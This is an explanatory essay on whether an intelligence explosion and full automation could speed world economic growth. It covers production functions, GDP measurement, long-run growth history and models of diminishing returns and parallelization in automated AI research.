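# How an intelligence explosion could speed up world economic growth

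## What world output is and what an intelligence explosion would change

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so its output doubles every 20 to 30 years. Some researchers and economists argue that artificial intelligence able to do all human work, including improving AI, would cut that doubling time to a year or less. They usually have in mind both an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises rapidly, and an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves and the production of goods rises rapidly.

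Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. "Final" means that a car counts but the steel in it isn't counted again. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country, and economists call it "real" when it is adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

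At a continuous growth rate g, output doubles in 0.69/g years. It doubles in 20 years at 3.5% growth and in 30 years at 2.3%, the IMF's forecast for the United States. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth above 30% a year "explosive". At 30%, output doubles in about 2.3 years by the same formula. Doubling in one year requires a continuous rate of 69%, which compounds to 100% over the year. After ten years, an economy growing at 3% is a third larger, while one that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger.

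Economists explain output by its inputs. *Capital* means produced things that serve in production, such as machines, buildings, chips and robots. *Labour* is human work. *Land*, in economic models, is any input whose quantity is fixed, so the word covers ores and sunlight as well as ground. A production function is a formula that turns amounts of these inputs, together with the level of technology, into an amount of output. One common form is

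Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.6 × N^0.1

where Y is output, A technology, K capital, L labour and N land. In plain words, 1% more capital adds about 0.3% to output, 1% more labour about 0.6%, 1% more land about 0.1%, and 1% better technology a full 1%. If markets are competitive and each input earns what an extra unit of it contributes, the exponents are also the *factor shares*, the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital, to workers and to landowners. A capital share of 0.3 is a conventional figure. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) starts from it and lets the share rise as AI output grows. The split between labour and land here is only illustrative.

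Doubling the capital in this formula, with everything else unchanged, raises output by 23%. Doubling it again raises output by another 23% but takes twice as many new machines, so each one adds less. Davidson explains that workers are eventually fully occupied running the machines they already have. Doubling both capital and labour raises output by 87% rather than 100%, because the supply of land is fixed.

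Under *full automation*, machines can do every task in production at a competitive cost. Factories can then build the workforce as well as the tools, so doubling the stock of machines raises output by 87%, compared with 23% before full automation. Much of the case for very fast growth depends on that difference. How far the result holds depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another and equals one in the formula above. If it is below one, the scarcer input limits output, but if it is above one, increasing the plentiful input can be enough to sustain growth.

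### Good's argument

The idea that machines might improve machines without human help dates from the early years of computing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for a little more money, one at the level of "the baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, meaning faster scientific progress than ever before. He also expected the machines to design robots efficient enough to cause unemployment.

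The better-known version came three years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge quotes this passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

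Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. If each improvement needs more research effort than the last, which economists call *diminishing returns to research*, new machines could arrive more and more slowly even though each is a better designer than the one before. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's paragraph as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", which he treated as open. Good, who guessed 1978 for the date, allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

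### From better AI to more output

Good's conclusion is about intelligence, and several more things have to happen before an intelligence explosion shows up in world output. Better AI has to speed up invention in general, not only the design of AI. Machines have to take over the physical and mental work that people now do, and they have to produce more machines. Eventually, if land and energy on Earth run short, growth has to draw on resources from space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes roughly this sequence. It starts from an estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year or more, while human research effort grows by about 4%. From this it infers a century of technological progress in less than a decade, followed by rapid industrial expansion and races for resources beyond Earth.

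Any step in this chain can fail by itself. AI progress may slow down because improvements get harder to find. Invention may lag behind AI where it depends on slow or costly experiments, and Forethought's paper predicts less acceleration in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics. Automation may also stop short of the whole economy. A necessary task that improves slowly is called a *weak link*. In a model they call very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti find that weak links make the acceleration "remarkably slow". Robots that could copy themselves will not do so if governments forbid it or if their owners prefer to consume the proceeds. Access to space may prove too expensive, which would cap growth eventually but not prevent the earlier growth.

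Economic growth could speed up even without an intelligence explosion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a range of growth models and find that automating production alone, so that machines can self-replicate, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even with no new technology and no superintelligence. An industrial explosion thus needs AI that matches human workers at a competitive price, but it could happen without Good's runaway improvement. Conversely, software could improve rapidly in a world with few robots while the output of steel and houses barely changed.

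### Why physical output and GDP can diverge

Binder's estimate concerns *physical output*, the quantities of goods that an economy makes, and GWP is a value. The two can part company because there is no natural way to add tonnes of steel to haircuts. Statisticians add up growth rates instead. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, writes the rule for consumption as

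g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

where g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, σ₁ is that good's share of total spending, and so on through all the goods. A good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 1% adds 0.2% to the total.

Suppose an economy's output of machine-made goods doubles every year, while its output of everything else, such as live music and personal care, grows by 1%. If each category starts with half of all spending, measured growth is at first 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 50%. If the price of machine-made goods also falls by 60% a year and spending on everything else stays constant, people buy twice as many machine-made goods each year at 40% of the previous price. Spending on those goods therefore falls by 20% a year, and their share of total spending falls too.

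| Year | Quantity of machine-made goods (start = 1) | Share of spending | Measured growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10% | 11% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 5% | 6% |

The factories have not slowed down at all. Growth on paper has dropped from about 50% to about 6% because the goods that double each year have become too cheap to carry much weight. (The table uses spending shares from the start of each year. Averaging start-of-year and end-of-year weights would give lower figures, about 40% at the outset, and the same decline.)

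The total depends just as heavily on the choice of prices. In this example, chaining the yearly rates makes the economy about 16 times larger after 13 years. Valuing all the goods at year 0 prices makes it about 4,100 times larger, while valuing them at year 13 prices makes it only 20% larger. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis ran into a mild form of this problem when computer prices collapsed. A comment on John Wentworth's essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* quotes the bureau's 1995 explanation that growth estimates had become highly sensitive to an arbitrary base year, so it would in effect use every year as a base year. For AI, Wentworth concludes that real GDP could look smooth even after a huge jump in technology, because whatever had not become cheap would dominate the figures. He prefers to value output at old prices. Trammell objects that old prices can mislead in the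 other direction. If caviar became very cheap and somebody built a car that ran on it, GDP at today's prices might grow enormously even though the world looked much the same.

Goods lose share as they get cheaper only if the lower price brings in few extra purchases, as when people already have nearly enough of them. If buyers in the example doubled their purchases each time the price halved, the share would stay at 50% and so would measured growth. If they more than doubled their purchases, the share would rise and growth would climb towards 100%. AI services are currently in this last group. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that in 2024 and 2025 US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000% a year. Those figures imply that the cost of a given amount of AI work fell by nearly nine-tenths a year, yet customers spent more in total.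 Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put the sector's money value at about $250 billion in 2025 and note that the national accounts were not designed to track this kind of activity.

The slow-growing goods in the table existed from the start, so the table illustrates Baumol's cost disease, in which goods whose production improves slowly take a growing share of spending and drag down average growth. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that goods that do not exist yet can cause the same drag. In its example, an economy makes a single good and grows by 2% a year. Full automation then makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity in both rises by 30% a year, and all the extra capacity goes into the second good, until people consume 66 units of it for each unit of the first. From then on, productivity in the first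 good doubles every year and productivity in the second stops growing. People keep spending 1/67 of their budget on the first good, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is less than before automation. Everybody is far better off with the second good, but without it measured growth would have been 100%.

This example proves that the outcome is possible, but Trammell does not offer it as a forecast. He thinks it much more likely than not that advanced enough AI would eventually push world growth above the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up. The example also assumes that production of a second good stops improving just as production of everything else speeds up. Trammell answers that more goods can follow, one after another, each slow to expand while it is new, so that every good eventually grows fast but GDP never does.

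Binder declines to convert his figures to GDP for a related reason. The conversion requires prices, and an industrial explosion would change them radically, since goods become exponentially cheaper once machines make everything, including more machines. He adds that physical output is the better guide to what is at stake, because military power, human employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built. His method also depends less on prices than most. At the maximum rate of expansion, everything in his model economy, from robots to electricity, grows at the same rate, so average growth is the same whatever prices are used to weight it.

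The refusal makes his results harder to compare with other people's. Binder's longer analysis, *The AI industrial explosion*, holds that if AI can fully automate the economy, economists who predict a few extra percentage points of growth are wrong by an order of magnitude. But those economists are predicting GDP, and his numbers are quantities of goods, so to contradict them he must also assume that the fast-growing goods keep a large share of spending. Heavy reinvestment would make that assumption true. GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so if half of all spending goes on new machines and the output of machines doubles every year, measured growth is around 50% or more, even if consumers have all the machine-made goods they want. The assumption is less likely to hold once the owners of the machines stop building and start to consume.

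## How growth sped up in the past and why it stopped speeding up

World economic growth of about 3% a year is recent. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated population and output back to AD 1. The growth rates below come from his *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), and the doubling times are based on his unrounded totals.

| Period | Population growth per year | GWP growth per year | Time for GWP to double |
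|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | about 5,400 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.32% | 215 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40% | 0.93% | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80% | 2.11% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 1.82% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93% | 4.90% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 1.62% | 3.05% | 23 years |

Apart from the decades of the two world wars, growth rose in every period until 1973, and then fell. According to the World Bank's *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025), growth will average 2.5% in the 2020s, the slowest pace of any decade since the 1960s.

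Maddison warned that the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture than later ones, and for dates before 1500 he drew heavily on a 1978 atlas of world population by McEvedy and Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Many entries in that atlas are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so the atlas is a poor guide to economic growth.

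Early incomes are even harder to estimate. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War population grew faster when income per person was higher. He assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate past incomes from population growth, so his figures are not independent evidence that population and income rose together. For the first millennium, his preferred series implies growth of about 0.065% a year, five times Maddison's rate. More recent data sets have not resolved this disagreement. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, last updated in July 2026, still takes all its growth rates before 1820 from Maddison.

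Even so, growth must have accelerated at some point. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report (and is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti), points out that people can't survive below a certain income. He puts income per person in the United States at about 100 times that minimum. At 2% a year, income grows 100-fold in about 230 years, so it can't have been growing that fast for much longer than that.

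### The loop between people and ideas

One explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. When most people lived near subsistence, more output meant more food and therefore more people. More people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas are important to this loop because any number of people can use the same one at once. If there is enough land, twice as many farmers on twice as many farms produce about twice as much grain without any new knowledge. If knowledge improves as well, output more than doubles.

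Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output, the economy can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 in the next generation and output to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

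A short equation shows why growth keeps speeding up. Suppose that the population P is always as large as output Y can feed, so that P = Y/m, where m is the subsistence income. Suppose also that the growth rate g is proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, so that g = cP, where c is a constant. Together these give

g = (c/m) × Y

Each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is *superexponential growth*, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2,000 years. Taken literally, this pattern makes output infinite at a definite date.

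In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman writes the relationship between growth and size as g = s × Y^B, where s sets the overall speed and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Ordinary exponential growth has B = 0 and the equation above has B = 1, but any B above zero leads to infinite output in finite time. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

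From about 1880, the loop broke in the developed countries. Families had fewer children as incomes rose, which economists call the demographic transition. Population stopped rising with output, so P = Y/m no longer holds, but g = cP still does. If new ideas were always equally easy to find, a constant population would give a constant growth rate. But ideas appear to get harder to find, so Davidson thinks it most likely that a rising number of researchers has kept growth steady. If so, growth should slow as population growth slows.

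In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and projected an infinite population for Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993, but it made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. By the projected date, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worried about low birth rates.

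### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides history into periods of steady growth instead of fitting one accelerating curve. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it will double every 6.3 years once the transition to industry is complete. Each growth rate is over 100 times the one before. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every one to three weeks.

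That extrapolation rests on only three jumps, one of which starts from the growth of animal brains. It also depends on the choice of model. Hanson's simpler version, which adds the modes together, fits the data almost as well but implies a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Both versions use De Long's preferred series, which multiplies growth since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods, an adjustment De Long calls somewhat arbitrary. The industrial mode is also partly a projection. The preferred model puts growth in 2020 halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth has been around 3%, and De Long's allowance for new goods would add only about 0.7 percentage points.

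Roodman fits the equation with B to GWP since 10,000 BC and adds random shocks, so that simulated histories can include setbacks like the Black Death. In the median simulation starting from 2019 output, GWP reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. A later version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), gives the same median year.

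Most of the historical figures lie close to the middle of Roodman's simulated range. But when he fits the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 comes out near the top of the range, and all four observations since 1990 are low. The model therefore underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth. If output followed a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, it would grow by nearly 9% in 2026, about three times the actual rate.

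Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, for instance because inventions take time to spread. In one simulation he adds natural resources that growth uses up, and output shoots up and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that AI is the most plausible route to another acceleration.

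### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson agrees that models like Roodman's can't be trusted for the period since 1900, because they assume that more output still leads to more people. But AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, an economy can use its output to build more AI systems, which then produce more ideas and raise output further.

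In the equations, P becomes the number of AI workers and m the yearly cost of running one. P = Y/m then holds again for whatever share of output goes into AI. In the farming era, a person's subsistence needs stayed roughly the same for thousands of years, but the cost of an AI worker falls as technology improves, which would make the new loop stronger than the old one. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, since without AI workers the number of researchers will grow more slowly.

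### Objections and replies

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through a long series of major inventions. Benjamin Jones points out that growth has, if anything, slowed, even though the cost of computing has fallen very quickly for decades. Davidson replies that the loop theory predicts steady growth once population stops responding to output. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than it looks, because most models that try to explain technological progress produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. His reply is consistent, but it doesn't strongly confirm the theory. Economists already knew that growth had levelled off when they added falling birth rates to these models, so the models' agreement with the modern record was partly built in.

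A more damaging possibility is that growth accelerated only once. Most research on very long-run growth describes a single transition around the industrial revolution, and Garfinkel suggests it was slow. A gradual rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 could look like part of a much longer trend. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years, and began to follow von Foerster's type of curve only around 1700.

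The best evidence for an older feedback loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Two rankings of five would match by chance only once in 120 times. Davidson acknowledges other explanations, however, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right. Davidson adds that a single past jump in growth wouldn't rule out another, and that anyone who rules one out needs to explain why.

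Benjamin Jones thinks growth of 30% a year is very unlikely. Davidson argues, in part, that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it might do so again. Jones objects that the ratio depends on an uncertain starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the same reasoning would make 300% plausible, and if it was zero, there would be no limit. He thinks history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

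Davidson accepts that this weakens the argument but doesn't abandon it. He proposes counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude arbitrarily low ones. He also points out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. But extrapolation can also fail, as von Foerster's curve shows.

Jones also notes that growth of 30% a year would raise living standards about 1,000-fold in 25 years. He compares this with the 100-fold rise from the starvation threshold to American incomes today, which amounts to two tenfold increases rather than three. Such a change would make most existing equipment and many skills worthless, and their owners would resist it. Most people already live in countries that have failed to adopt much of the technology available to them. Jones's other main argument is about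 weak links.

In response, Davidson points out that some people already consume over $1 million a year, about 100 times average output per person. Giving everyone the same goods would take 18 years at 30% growth and would require no new kinds of product. He thinks it wouldn't require much new infrastructure either, but that is harder to believe, since the houses and aircraft would have to be built. His other example, AI advisers with expert knowledge of medicine or law, avoids much of that construction but is a weaker answer to concerns about political resistance. Davidson expects places with looser rules to prosper and others to copy them, but many countries still lag far behind the richest ones, which suggests that copying can take a long time.

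The historical curves contain no information about AI. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from output figures alone and would be the same if thinking machines were impossible, so it does not independently support forecasts of when AI will match human workers. The past gives some reason to expect faster growth if output can once again produce more workers and researchers, but not to expect any particular speed. A child takes nearly two decades to become a worker and a computer takes much less time, so the values of s and B that describe farming societies may not apply to an economy of machines.

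## Automated research and the rate of invention

How fast machines could invent things depends on how many machine researchers there are and on how much harder each invention is to find than the one before. Growth economists measure the rising difficulty with a single number, β. Let S be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software. With a constant amount of research, S improves according to

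dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is the improvement per year. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), so each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The examples below all start at S = 1 with a continuous growth rate of 100% a year.

| β | S after t years | Time for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/(1 − t) | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Explosion: S is infinite after one year |
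| 0 | e^t | 8.3 months each | Exponential growth |
| 1 | 1 + t | 1, 2 and 4 years | Slowing growth |

Any β below zero produces an explosion in this sense, and any β above zero makes growth slow down, although S keeps rising. Roodman's curve for world output has the same form, with β equal to −B.

If the number of researchers stays constant, experience points to slowing growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. (Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.) To allow for this, the equation needs a term R for research effort:

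dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Growth then stays constant only if R rises by about β% for every 1% rise in S.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of the software lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input, R, is then proportional to software efficiency, S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1−β). An explosion now requires β to be below one instead of below zero. If AI can do only a fraction f of the research and people do the rest, R grows in proportion to S^f, so β has to be below f.

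### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

AI systems that do research can work on more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that speed one another up. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of work AI can do, and AI can use that capacity to improve either one. Higher economic output also pays for more chips and more research. The paper calls growth "explosive" when its percentage rate keeps rising, whether or not it exceeds 30% a year.

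A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. The amount of AI work available, often called effective compute, is software efficiency multiplied by chip quality and by the quantity of chips. If AI does a fraction f of the research in a field, 1% more effective compute adds f% to the field's research effort. Because improvements get harder to find, that extra effort eventually raises the field's technology by f/β%. If the quantity of chips is fixed, the loop reinforces itself when 1% more effective compute eventually leads to more than 1% of further improvement:

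f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Here S stands for software and H for hardware.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for research in general. After software efficiency doubles, it takes twice as much research effort to keep improving it at the same rate. The increase is only 15% after chip performance doubles, but after technology in general doubles, it takes nearly nine times as much effort. With these values, the condition becomes f_S + 5f_H > 1, so a given amount of automation counts five times as much in hardware research as in software research.

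The calculation for output has two more terms. Better general technology raises output directly, and again through the extra capital that the added output funds. If capital earns 30% of income, these two effects together contribute f/(3.1 × 0.7), or 0.46f. Automating a fraction f of the labour in ordinary production contributes another f. Adding up the terms gives the thresholds that the paper reports.

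| What AI automates | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research alone | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | f + 5f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and production | f + 5f + 0.46f + f > 1 | 13% |

Software research alone is not in the table because, with β at 1, even full automation would only reach the borderline between exponential growth and an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule behind these calculations. It puts the strength of every feedback loop into a matrix, and growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds one.

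The thresholds are surprisingly low, but they mark only the point at which growth would eventually begin to accelerate. An economy just past 13% might take a very long time to speed up noticeably. People can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The thresholds also depend heavily on β for hardware. If it were 1 instead of 0.2, perhaps because chips were approaching physical limits, the threshold would rise from 17% to 50% for software and hardware together and from 13% to 29% for automation everywhere.

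The calculations also treat research tasks as fairly easy to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

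In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity (the point at which the equations give infinite output) within six years. The 5% is important because, in the simplified condition, full automation of software research contributes 1.0 to the sum and the rest of the economy adds about 0.3, most of it from hardware. The simulation follows recent trends in AI progress, but it assumes full automation of software research from the start, so the six years do not include the time needed to get there. It also assumes that the same rates of diminishing returns hold far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

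### Estimates of diminishing returns

Researchers usually report the inverse of β, called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above one, fully automated software research would accelerate. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort to improve it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. In continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

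Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. The last column of this table shows the pace of progress each one implies, assuming that AI does all the research, computing power is fixed and no two researchers duplicate each other's work.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |
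| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |

Only the range for language models is entirely above one. Chan and colleagues rely on a study with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

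Small changes in the data can turn acceleration into slowdown. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, but laboratories have also been buying more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include that computing power and estimate that research effort grows about threefold a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency figure by their effort figure gives an r of 0.84, which implies a slowdown. Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more, from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year in the studies they review, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process.

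It is also possible that r will not stay constant. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Some improvements clearly have a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, low-level chip code that already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency. If AI were very good at optimising such code but poor at inventing new methods, progress would speed up briefly and then stall.

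Tadepalli questions a different assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Standard models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore argues that AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also quickly become able to do a larger share of research tasks. People would remain the limiting factor if AI only became more efficient, and the same computing power would be spread over more tasks if its efficiency didn't improve.

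Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* to measure the range of tasks. This is the length of the tasks an AI system completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Given the mix of short and long tasks in research, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. A condition holds if its score is above one, and both hold at the central estimates, with scores of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, and appears in 80% of the simulations.

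### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The largest AI companies now employ thousands. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that so many artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. But they could speed up progress a lot without causing an explosion, because a million researchers are useful only if there is enough different work for them to do at the same time.

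Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that duplicated work adds less in research than in production. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two teams that write the same paper have produced little more than one team. Standard models allow for some duplication, but in them each further doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same percentage, so with enough researchers progress could be arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

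AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Each part of a training run needs the results of earlier parts, and more chips allow more runs side by side without making any single run faster. Trying every possible model at once is impossible. A model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a store that held them all. The researchers also have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

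Trammell calls whatever makes this possible *parallelization technology*. Examples include software for coordinating teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test many designs at once. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. The outcome depends on how fast those means improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds.
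- If they improve more slowly than that, but still outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Suppose β is 0.5 and AI does all the research. If every researcher is useful, each doubling of software efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. If the number who can usefully work at once grows only with S^0.75, each doubling takes 84% as long. If it grows with S^0.5, every doubling takes the same time. The historical estimates of r would be the same in all three cases because, in Trammell's view, the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit until now.

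The argument makes a fast explosion less certain but doesn't show that it won't happen. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain in how many can work together. The limit might then matter only after AI had already sped up research a great deal. Individual systems could also get smarter. But copies of a model today tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied this limit, but researchers could test for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

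### Whether fixed computing power limits research

AI researchers need computing power both to think and to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If the supply of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share roughly the same number of experiments.

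How much additional researchers speed up invention depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. If the elasticity is one and both inputs have equal weight, a thousand times as many researchers with the same experiments produce about 32 times as much research effort. If it is one half, they produce only about twice as much, and a million times as many would add almost nothing more. Better-chosen experiments can replace a larger number of careless ones, which suggests a high elasticity, but researchers cannot replace experiments entirely.

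Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of that kind. But laboratories may use the savings to train more capable models, and experiments on the older, smaller ones may then reveal too little, so the number of informative experiments might not rise.

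The available data do not settle how well research labor can substitute for computing power. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to infer the elasticity of substitution from how laboratories responded to changes in chip prices and salaries. The attempt was inconclusive, and published estimates range from zero, which means strict complements, to values that imply good substitutes.

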